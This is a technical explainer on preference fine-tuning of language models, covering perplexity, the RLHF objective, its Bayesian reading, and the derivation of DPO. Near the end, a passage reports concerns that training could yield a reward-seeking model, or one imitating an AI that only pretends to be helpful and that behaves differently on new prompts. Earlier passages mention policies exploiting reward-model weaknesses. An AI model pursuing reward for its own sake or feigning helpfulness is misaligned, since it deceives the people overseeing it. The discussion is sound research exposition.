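# Log-likelihood, perplexity and reward in the preference fine-tuning of language models

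## Likelihood, perplexity, reward and the optimum in question

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, and produces a response by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. Training on a large body of writing makes a model good at continuing text, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example from early work with GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model responded with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further, and much of this training uses preferences, meaning judgements about which of two responses is better.

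Preference fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a function that scores responses in agreement with preference judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn a high average score, or expected reward. In the direct form, they skip the reward model and minimise a loss built only from likelihoods, the probabilities that language models give to the judged responses. Whether the two forms lead to the same model depends on what expected reward and likelihood measure, and on what "the same model" means.

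### From token probabilities to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to y_T, the chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The distribution π over whole responses is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the field's usual convention of treating the prompt as a single state and the entire response as a single action, so the reward is given to the whole response rather than to individual tokens.

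The log-likelihood of a response y to a prompt x is log π(y|x), the sum of the response's token log-probabilities (natural logarithms throughout). For example, a prompt might ask for the largest planet and the response might be "It is Jupiter", followed by an end-of-response token. The table gives invented probabilities for this example under a fine-tuned policy π and under the reference policy π_ref, the fixed model from which fine-tuning started.

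| Token | π | log π | π_ref | log π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| is | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| Jupiter | 0.625 | −0.470 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| end of response | 0.25 | −1.386 | 0.125 | −2.079 |
| Whole response | 0.0625 | −2.773 | 0.02 | −3.912 |

The log-likelihood ratio is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which here is −2.773 + 3.912 = 1.139. Its exponential is 3.125, so fine-tuning has made this response about three times as likely as before. A negative ratio would mean that fine-tuning had made the response less likely.

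Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average token log-probability. For the fine-tuned policy, the average is −2.773/4 = −0.693 and the perplexity is 2; for the reference policy, the perplexity is 2.66. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice between two tokens at every step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour probability 1/3 has perplexity 3 on any text, while a model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has perplexity 1.89 on a text of four reds and a blue.

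Perplexity is an average per token, so it does not determine how probable a response is. For example, another response to the same prompt with eight tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a perplexity of 2, the same as "It is Jupiter". But its probability is 0.5⁸, about 0.004, so the policy produces it one sixteenth as often. Responses with the same probability can also differ in perplexity. An eight-token response with probability 0.0625, the same as "It is Jupiter", has a perplexity of about 1.41.

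Researchers usually use perplexity to compare models on the same text. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, report perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 on 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* for models that use zero, one and two preceding words. Because the number of tokens is fixed, the model with the lowest perplexity also gives the text the highest probability. Preference fine-tuning instead compares two responses under one model, and the responses often differ in length. The response with the lower perplexity may then also have the lower probability, so a loss based on total log-likelihood can rank the two responses differently from a loss based on the average per token. *SimPER* (2025), which trains on the perplexity of individual responses, uses the average.

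The log-likelihood ratio equals the number of tokens times the logarithm of the ratio of the reference perplexity to the policy's perplexity. In the example, this is 4 × log(2.66/2), or 1.139 when calculated from the unrounded perplexities.

### The RLHF pipeline and its objective

*Back to Basics* (2024) traces the standard pipeline for language models to work by Ziegler and colleagues. It has three steps.

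1. Supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the pretrained model on prompts with good responses, typically written by people, by maximising the log-likelihood of those responses. The resulting model usually serves as π_ref.
2. Reward modelling. The model generates several responses to each prompt, annotators compare them, and developers fit a reward model r(x,y) to the comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add one that returns a single number.
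3. Policy optimisation. Starting from the supervised model, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards those that score well.

A labelled pair consists of a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt is a question about what malaria is. The chosen response includes a definition quoted from a public health agency, and the rejected one is a claim not to know.

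The third step has this objective:

maximise over π: E_x [ E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ]

The outer average runs over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy π. The KL term is therefore an expected log-likelihood ratio, so the RLHF objective already includes likelihood.

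The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu and colleagues explain that without it the policy can drift far from the supervised model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving, and *Back to Basics* adds that the text loses coherence. The objective has a single maximiser with a closed form, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r(x,y)/β), but there are too many possible responses to compute it by listing them all. Developers approximate it, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update.

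The best-known early result is InstructGPT, from 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of much larger models without this training. It also notes that developers of production systems rarely run the pipeline just once. They keep revising the preference data and the reward models, so the objective changes over time.

### What preferences reveal about reward

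To get from comparisons to a reward, almost all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a reward and that y_w beats y_l with probability

σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731 and a gap of 2 gives 0.881. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the labelled pairs, which is logistic regression on reward differences. This maximises the likelihood of the labels rather than of the responses.

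The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same number c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Preferences therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. This is harmless for RLHF, because the constant shifts every policy's expected reward equally and so does not change which policy is best. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" on these grounds. This goes too far, because doubling all the rewards turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and so changes the predicted preferences.

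The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption about people. It rules out systematic cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but Raheja and Pochhi report that such cycles occur in human preferences. Zhao treats the model as a local approximation that gives a convenient loss, since real labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions and disagreement about values.

### Two directions of divergence

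For distributions p and q, KL(p‖q) is the sum over outcomes of p · log(p/q). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. When training aims for a target distribution, forward KL is KL(target‖policy), an average over samples from the target, and reverse KL is KL(policy‖target), an average over samples from the policy.

Take a target that gives two outcomes the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and compare two policies that both miss it.

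| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.429 | 0.181 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.223 |

Forward KL is lower for the even policy, and reverse KL is lower for the lopsided one. The lopsided policy almost never produces an outcome that makes up a fifth of the target. Forward KL averages over the target, so it penalises this omission heavily. As the policy's probability for the rarer outcome falls to zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL rises only to 0.223. This is why forward KL is commonly called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

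Preference fine-tuning uses both directions of KL divergence. Supervised training on samples from a target minimises forward KL, because the average of −log π over those samples differs from KL(target‖π) only by a term independent of π. The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), with π_ref in place of the target.

### Three senses of "the same optimum"

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct method, fits the Bradley–Terry model with β times the log-likelihood ratio as the reward. Two recent texts seem to disagree about DPO but need not contradict each other. Zhao presents DPO and RLHF as two routes connected by one mathematical identity, which concerns the policy that an ideal version of each method would reach. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, classify methods by what they optimise during training,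 and place DPO outside their framework because it replaces expected reward with a different objective.

The claim that two methods "have the same optimum" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that they share a population optimum, meaning that the same policy minimizes both losses given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. Forward and reverse KL to a common target have the same optimum in this sense, because each is zero only at the target.

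A stronger claim is that two losses have the same solution within a limited model class, which matters because real networks cannot represent every distribution. If the only policies available were the two in the table above, minimising forward KL would select the even one and minimising reverse KL the lopsided one, although the two losses share a population optimum. Many proofs avoid this problem by assuming realisability, which means that the model class contains the optimum.

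The strongest claim is that they produce the same model after real training on finite data. Whether this holds depends on the number of preference pairs, the noise in the labels, the optimiser, when training stops, and coverage, which is the extent to which the preference data include the responses that the policies being compared can produce. A larger sample does not guarantee better coverage, because comparisons between responses A and B do not determine the reward of a third response C, however many comparisons there are.

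The views often differ over which of these senses is meant. A proof about population optima and an experiment in which two trained models differ can both be right.

### A running example and five views

One small case is enough to compare the methods by hand. A prompt has three possible responses of equal length, and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | log π_ref | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.511 | 0 |
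| B | 0.3 | −1.204 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.303 | 2 |

Under the reference policy, A has the highest likelihood, the lowest perplexity and the lowest reward. Because the responses are equally long, likelihood and perplexity rank them alike, and length cannot explain any disagreement between methods here. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, people prefer B to A and C to B with probability 0.731 each, and C to A with probability 0.881. Leaving the policy at π_ref gives an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so the RLHF objective equals 0.5. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.303, so its objective is −0.303. The best policy must therefore move probability towards C while leaving some on A and B.

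Five views compete over how to describe that policy and how to reach it.

- On the variational view, maximising reward under a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the RLHF optimum as the posterior.
- The view behind DPO is that β times the log-likelihood ratio already serves as an implicit reward, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary.
- Others regard alignment as imitation, in which the task is to match the distribution of the responses that people prefer.
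- Supporters of SimPO and *SimPER* discard the reference policy as well, and train on the average token log-probability or on perplexity itself.
- Defenders of explicit reward models hold that scoring the policy's own fresh responses supplies information that a fixed set of labelled pairs lacks.

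## Reward maximisation as variational inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the two aims of the RLHF objective, collecting reward and staying near the reference policy, are parts of a single inference problem. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the product to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. In their interpretation, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the likelihood for each response, and the RLHF optimum is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the member closest to it.

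### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt x, and shorten π(y|x) to π and r(x,y) to r. Define

Z = Σ_y π_ref · exp(r/β) and π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, and dividing by it makes π* sum to 1. The RLHF objective can then be rewritten in four steps.

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

= E_π[ r − β log π + β log π_ref ], by the definition of KL

= β E_π[ log(π_ref · exp(r/β)) − log π ], taking out β and moving r/β inside the logarithm

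= β E_π[ log Z + log π* − log π ], because π_ref · exp(r/β) = Z · π*

= β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term of the last line does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero only at π*. So π* is the only maximiser, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z. This KL term measures the policy's divergence from the posterior π*, whereas the KL penalty in the original objective measures its divergence from the reference policy.

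The two objectives differ only by a constant and the positive factor β, so they rank every pair of policies in the same way. They therefore have the same solution within any limited model class, including one that does not contain π*. The derivation requires only β > 0 and a finite Z, so it holds regardless of where the reward came from.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum differently. It splits the penalty into the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, and an expected log-likelihood under π_ref. The entropy term makes the objective strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum. Every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability at this maximum. The formula also implies that a response with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero, however high its reward.

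### The running example, with and without the penalty

For the three-response example, with β = 1, the calculation is short.

| Response | π_ref | exp(r) | Product | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.34 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.154 | 1 |

The objective at the optimum is log 2.154 = 0.768. Leaving the policy at π_ref gave 0.5, and always answering C gave −0.303. These values fall short of the optimum by 0.268 and 1.070, which are the reverse KL divergences of the two policies from π*. The update also follows the odds form of Bayes' rule. C is one sixth as likely as A under the prior, and the reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds by e² = 7.39, so C ends up 1.23 times as likely as A.

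Lowering β strengthens the update.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL(π*‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Without the KL term, the objective is the expected reward, which here equals 2 − 2π(A) − π(B). Any probability on A or B lowers it, so the best policy always answers C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it happens even without a bad reward or poor exploration. If the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still produce only the top-scoring response, or only those tied for the top. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied.

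The penalty prevents complete collapse by keeping every response's probability above zero, but that probability can be negligible in practice. At β = 0.1, response A has a probability of about one in 80 million. At β = 1, the optimal policy spreads probability more evenly than the reference policy, with an entropy of 1.09 compared with 0.90.

### The objective as a lower bound on the evidence

Korbak and colleagues also derive the same objective from a framework called control as inference. Levine (2018) gives the standard account in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The framework adds a yes-or-no variable O to a decision problem, where O = 1 means that an action was "optimal", and sets the probability of O = 1 to the exponential of the reward. The decision-maker then infers which actions are probable given that O = 1. Levine grants that the definition may look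 "peculiar and arbitrary" and defends it by the posterior it produces.

For a whole response, with β included, the definition is p(O=1|y) = exp(r/β). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Levine points out that any reward with an upper limit can be made to meet this condition, because subtracting the maximum from every reward gives an equivalent problem.

log p(O=1) = log Σ_y π_ref · exp(r/β)

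= log Σ_y π · [ π_ref · exp(r/β) / π ], multiplying and dividing by π

≥ Σ_y π · log[ π_ref · exp(r/β) / π ], because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms

= E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π_ref).

The last line is the RLHF objective divided by β. Statisticians call it an evidence lower bound because it cannot exceed the log-probability of the evidence, here log p(O=1). The gap between the bound and this log-probability is KL(π‖π*), so improving the policy tightens the bound, which becomes exact when π equals the posterior π*.

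In the running example, subtracting 2 turns the rewards of A, B and C into −2, −1 and 0, so their probabilities of O = 1 are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. The average over the reference policy is p(O=1) = 0.292, with logarithm −1.232. The bound is −1.5 for the reference policy and −2.303 for the policy that always answers C, which leaves the same gaps of 0.268 and 1.070 as before. These probabilities also give a way to sample from π*, the distribution that RLHF aims for, without any training. If we draw responses from π_ref and keep each one with its probability of O = 1, we keep about 29% of the draws, and those follow π* exactly.

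In Levine's general setting, an agent's environment may respond unpredictably to its actions. This complication doesn't arise for single responses, because appending a token to a text has a deterministic result. When the environment is unpredictable, conditioning on O = 1 amounts to assuming that it will respond favourably. Suppose an action yields a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 and −4 otherwise. Its expected reward is −3.2, but the logarithm of its expected exponentiated reward is 1.70, so the inference ranks it above an action that always yields 1. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's behaviour fixed and letting only the policy vary, which brings back ordinary expected values.

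### When the policy cannot represent the posterior

The direction of KL matters once the model class excludes π*, and the RLHF objective commits training to reverse KL.

A target distribution over two-word greetings might give "Good morning" and "Guten Tag" probability 0.49 each, and the mixtures "Good Tag" and "Guten morning" 0.01 each. A policy that has to choose the first and second words independently cannot produce both greetings often and the mixtures rarely.

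| Response | Target | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good morning | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| Guten Tag | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Good Tag | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Guten morning | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

The policy that minimises forward KL covers both greetings, but half of its output is nonsense. Minimising reverse KL gives a policy that mostly produces one greeting and rarely the other. A mirror-image policy that mostly produces "Guten Tag" does equally well. The reverse KL is 1.27 for the policy that covers both greetings and 0.67 for the policy that concentrates on one, so at β = 1 the RLHF objective is 0.60 higher for the latter.

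Several recent papers attribute the loss of variety in models trained to reason to reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the standard algorithms all minimise reverse KL and so tend to concentrate on one solution, while forward KL would cover the alternatives but requires samples from a target that nobody can sample directly. The greeting example supports this only in part, because real language models choose each token based on the earlier ones and could easily represent the example's target. Reverse KL explains lost variety only where limited capacity or imperfect optimisation keeps the trained model from matching π*. Otherwise the loss must come from π* itself, for instance because β is small.

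*SAGE* (2026) locates the problem in π*. For rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it argues that the multiplicative form of the optimum sharpens the modes of the reference policy and suppresses rare responses. But with this reward, π* multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, so the relative probabilities of correct responses don't change. A correct solution that is 20 times rarer than another under π_ref is still 20 times rarer under π*.

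Reversing the direction of the penalty differs from reversing the direction of the fit. A penalty based on KL(π_ref‖π) has a different optimum from the usual one based on KL(π‖π_ref). In the running example it gives about 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so the posterior formula holds for the usual penalty but not for KL penalties in general. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two penalties in mathematical training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The usual penalty worked better. According to the paper, this is probably because the reversed one kept the policy more random than is useful for mathematics.

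*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines several implementations of the usual penalty that add a KL estimate to the loss, and finds that their average gradient is not the intended one. Training with such code may not move the policy towards π*, even if π* maximises the stated objective.

### Sampling from the posterior without training

Treating reward maximisation as inference has a practical advantage, because developers can define a target distribution first and then choose how to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues note that this also separates two kinds of failure, a target that doesn't match what people want and a poor approximation to a good target. Variational inference is one way to approximate the target. Sampling is another, and it can work even when developers can't access the model's parameters.

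*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents built on proprietary models, which outsiders can query but not fine-tune. The prior is the unmodified agent's distribution over whole trajectories (sequences of states), and the target posterior is that prior multiplied by exp(r/β). The method, AMC, runs 15 trajectories in parallel. At chosen steps, it weights each trajectory by how promising it looks, then draws a new set of 15 from the old one according to the weights. This tends to duplicate promising trajectories and drop poor ones. As the number of trajectories grows, the weighted set converges to the posterior.

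The exact weights require a "soft value", the logarithm of the expected exponentiated future reward. Hwang and colleagues instead train a smaller open model to predict the ordinary expected reward, which is easier to estimate but not equal to the soft value. In the running example, before any response begins, the soft value is 0.768 and the expected reward is 0.5.

AMC was tested on online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting tasks from a computer game (TextCraft). The baseline, best-of-15, runs 15 independent trajectories and keeps the one with the highest reward. AMC is also scored on its best trajectory.

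| Task | Agent's model | Single run | Best-of-15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single run comes from having 15 attempts, and AMC usually improves on that a little further. However, AMC does worse than best-of-15 for GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this agent's short, confident trajectories gave the value model too little variety to learn from, so AMC discarded good attempts.

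Hwang and colleagues also compared AMC with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. On SciWorld, with the same 3-billion-parameter model, AMC overtook GRPO once it had 25 trajectories, though the GRPO scores came from an earlier paper. These results show that the posterior is a useful guide for search, but not that AMC samples from it accurately, because keeping only the best trajectory deliberately departs from the posterior. Levine's warning about luck also applies, since they include the environment's behaviour in the prior. This does little harm when an agent can make many attempts and keep one, but it would matter if every attempt had lasting consequences.

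### Maximising a marginal likelihood

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, start from the same objective and change it. They write it as the expected value of R = r + β log π_ref, plus β times the policy's entropy. They then drop the entropy term and maximise

log Σ_y π · exp(R).

This resembles the log-probability of the evidence, but with the trained policy in place of the prior. In the variational derivation, log p(O=1) is fixed and the policy approximates the posterior, whereas here the policy changes to make the evidence more probable. Without the entropy term, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest R, which is also the most probable response under the posterior π*. In the running example, R is −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C, so the policy would always answer B.

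Najafi and Fyshe's method, MMPO, approximates the sum with the two responses in a labelled pair. Each response's score s is its log-likelihood under the policy plus a stand-in for R, which they build from fixed constants and the reference log-likelihood and then rescale across the batch. The gradient raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response with weight σ(s_w − s_l) and that of the rejected response with weight σ(s_l − s_w). Both weights are positive, so this term alone makes the rejected response more likely too. To push the scores apart, they therefore add a second term modelled on DPO, log σ(s_w − s_l).

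The two terms have a simple sum:

log(exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)) + log σ(s_w − s_l) = s_w,

because σ(s_w − s_l) equals exp(s_w) divided by exp(s_w) + exp(s_l). The rejected response cancels out. What remains is the log-likelihood of the chosen response plus a quantity that training cannot change. The loss in the code that Najafi and Fyshe print therefore has the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, a form of imitation, and β has no effect on it.

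Najafi and Fyshe trained four models on about 73,000 preference pairs. Two language models then judged each model's responses against its responses from before preference training. The table gives each method's highest win rate and, in brackets, its accuracy on ten general benchmarks at that point.

| Model size | MMPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1% (34.1) | 16.3% (32.8) |
| 360 million | 67.5% (36.5) | 71.8% (35.0) |
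| 1 billion | 67.3% (43.9) | 51.5% (43.7) |
| 8 billion | 63.4% (54.8) | 64.5% (57.4) |

MMPO does much better than DPO on two of the small models. At 8 billion parameters, where memory limits led Najafi and Fyshe to train only a small set of added weights, DPO leads on both measures. DPO's win rate of 16.3% on the smallest model means it made that model far worse than its starting point, so MMPO's lead there reflects DPO's failure as much as MMPO's merit.

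Najafi and Fyshe also found that MMPO's results barely changed with β, which they attribute mainly to the rescaling of scores. The cancellation explains this more directly. It also implies that removing the rescaling should make no difference, yet they report a slightly higher win rate and a lower peak accuracy without the rescaling. Either results vary that much between runs, or the code they ran differs from the printed version. Either way, the experiments offer little support for the marginal-likelihood theory and are better evidence that further training on good responses helps small models.

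### Whether the reward counts as evidence

Maximising the RLHF objective is exactly equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to π*, whatever the reward. If the reward were the number of commas in a response, the optimum would still be π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. Calling that distribution a posterior further assumes that r/β is the log-likelihood of something people have observed, or at least want to condition on.

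The claim is literally true in some cases. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This interpretation requires β to be 1. Setting β to 0.5 squares the probability, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive, and setting it to 0.1 raises the probability to the tenth power, which counts one judgement ten times.

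This account suits a reward fitted to preferences less well, because the exponential is a convenient choice that preference data do not require. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(C) − r(A)) is the odds that a person prefers C to A, so at β = 1 the update multiplies the relative probability of two responses by the preference odds. But the natural event to condition on would be that a response beats some fixed alternative with reward r₀, which has probability σ(r − r₀). If the alternative is as good as B, the posterior in the running example is 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19, which is much closer to the reference model than the RLHF optimum is. The two agree only if the alternative is so good that every response would almost certainly lose to it, because σ(t) is close to exp(t) when t is very negative.

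*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes rewards that correspond to a clear condition from rewards that don't. Fully maximising a reward of 1 for pictures that contain a cat and 0 for all others corresponds to conditioning on the picture containing a cat. A reward for how beautiful people find the picture corresponds to no clear condition, because the model might optimise for beauty itself or for whatever these particular judges score highly.

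Reward models are also wrong in places, which is a point in favour of the Bayesian reading. Korbak (2024) argues in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that nobody can be sure of having the right reward, and that the prior is a safeguard because human writing carries much information about what people value. This protection weakens as β gets smaller. If the reward model gives C a reward of 2 when it deserves 0, C's probability at β = 1 rises from 0.07 to 0.34. An error of size δ multiplies a response's odds by exp(δ/β), which for this error is 7.4 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5.

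A large β gives the reward less weight, as a Bayesian would do with evidence they distrusted. But it discounts every reward equally, including those the reward model gets right. More seriously, the posterior ignores how much is known about the reward. Two reward models that gave the same scores would produce the same π*, even if one was fitted to ten comparisons and the other to a million. In ordinary inference, more data would mean a firmer update. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies a related shortcoming in Levine's formulation. Reinforcement learning means controlling a partly unknown system, and the paper proposes a modified framework that treats the unknown part as a problem of statistical inference.

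In practice developers choose β by trying values and looking at the results. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such choices. Choosing β this way does not support the word "likelihood", whereas calibrating it against the measured reliability of the reward would. Hubinger and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty increased the reward model's score at a given distance from the reference policy, but not the true reward. Stopping training early gave as much true reward. The prior's protection may therefore come from staying close to π_ref by any means, rather than from the particular shape of the posterior.

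Korbak and colleagues list as a further weakness that the Bayesian account has yet to explain why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) during training, as an earlier RLHF study found. This weakness may be less serious than they suggest, because the formula for π* implies such a relation across different values of β when updates are small. The gain in expected reward is then close to the square root of 2 · V · KL, where V is the variance of the reward under π_ref. In the running example, the gain divided by the square root of KL stays between 0.99 and 1.06 from β = 2 down to β = 0.1. This is a partial explanation because it describes a series of optima, not the path of a single training run.

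Korbak's claim applies only in the limit of training, where the model reaches the optimum. He distinguishes it from what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, that models trained in practice behave like the original predictor conditioned on some fact. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Training for helpfulness might produce a model that predicts what a helpful assistant would write, or one that pursues high reward as a goal of its own. They add that even a conditioned predictor could have settled on the wrong condition, such as text by an AI that pretends to be helpful. A conditioned predictor and a reward-seeking model could score equally well during training and then behave differently on new prompts, and we cannot use the algebra of the posterior to determine which one training has produced.

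## The log-likelihood ratio as the reward

The Bayesian account takes a reward as given and derives the best policy for it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with a policy and solves for the reward that would make it optimal. That reward is β times the log-likelihood ratio, plus a constant for each prompt, so developers can fit it to preference labels by adjusting the language model itself.

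The argument against a separate reward model is that RLHF is needlessly indirect. It trains a second network to define a target policy, then uses reinforcement learning to approximate that policy, even though the policy's formula is already known. DPO skips both steps. For each labelled pair, it computes the log-likelihoods of the two responses under the policy and the reference policy, without sampling responses during training.

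Information theory supports the same conclusion. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the labels used to fit it. Sampling new responses adds no human judgements either, because the same reward model scores them. (Their own experiments nevertheless favour the two-stage method.)

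### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms of the RLHF optimum π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z for a real model. But it depends only on the prompt, so the two β log Z terms cancel in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

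The probability that y_w beats y_l is σ of the right-hand side, which contains two policies and no reward. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and maximises the likelihood of the labels. With r̂(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) for the implicit reward, the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) ) ].

This is the usual reward-model loss with r̂ in place of the reward model. DPO therefore still fits a reward by logistic regression and differs only in the set of functions it searches. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry.

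For "It is Jupiter", the log-likelihood ratio was 1.139. Suppose that a rejected response to the same prompt has a ratio of −0.5, and that β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.164, and the model predicts that people prefer "It is Jupiter" with probability 0.541. A predicted probability of 0.881 at this β would require the log-likelihood ratios to differ by 20, which means changing the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of 485 million. In long responses, small changes per token can produce this difference, since a shift of 0.2 per token adds up to 20 over 100 tokens.

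### How the loss moves probability

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[ σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ) ].

A training step raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is the better one. Before training, π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight approaches 1 when the model ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin and 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* prints this weight with its sign reversed, but the main text is correct. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without the weight can make the model degenerate.

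The weight also determines where training stops. In the running example, 88.1% of labels for the pair of C and A favour C. Once the implicit rewards differ by 2, each of these labels pushes C up relative to A with weight 0.119, and each of the other 11.9% pushes it down with weight 0.881. The gap stays at 2 because the total push is the same in both directions (0.881 × 0.119). If every label favoured C, nothing would push C down and the gap would keep growing.

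### The population optimum in the running example

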